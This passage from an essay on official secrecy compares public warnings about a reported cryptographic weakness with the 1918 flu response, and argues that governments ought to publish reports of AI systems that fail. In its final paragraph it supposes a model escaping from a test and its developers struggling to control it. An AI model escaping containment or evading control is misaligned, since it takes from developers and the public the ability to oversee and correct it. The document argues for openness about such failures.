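By 5 December officials and companies had published the information in the first row, and Prince had disclosed most of the information in the second. This information was enough for a company to begin changing its systems, so the government did not suppress the basic warning, at least not after 2 December. The American and British agencies also told people what to do. The NCSC called for "urgent action", whereas Newsholme's Board had issued no such call in the summer of 1918.

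Without the missing details, cryptographers do not know which method is weak and cannot check whether "no immediate threat" is true. Governments could reduce the problem by showing the findings to independent experts from several countries and letting them publish a judgment without disclosing the method. Anthropic did something similar with its research of 30 November. Outside cryptographers studied the attack before publication, and independent experts then said publicly that it was not practical.

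The case for secrecy is weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself. A report that a model escaped from a test, or that its developers struggle to control it, helps an attacker far less than a method for breaking encryption would. It could reveal something about how advanced American models are, and publishing exactly how the model escaped might be risky. But developers in China and elsewhere could face the same problem with their own models, and an early warning might persuade them to take more care. A government that kept such a failure secret would be withholding safety information from its rival as well as from its own people, who could be harmed if the rival's model got out of control.
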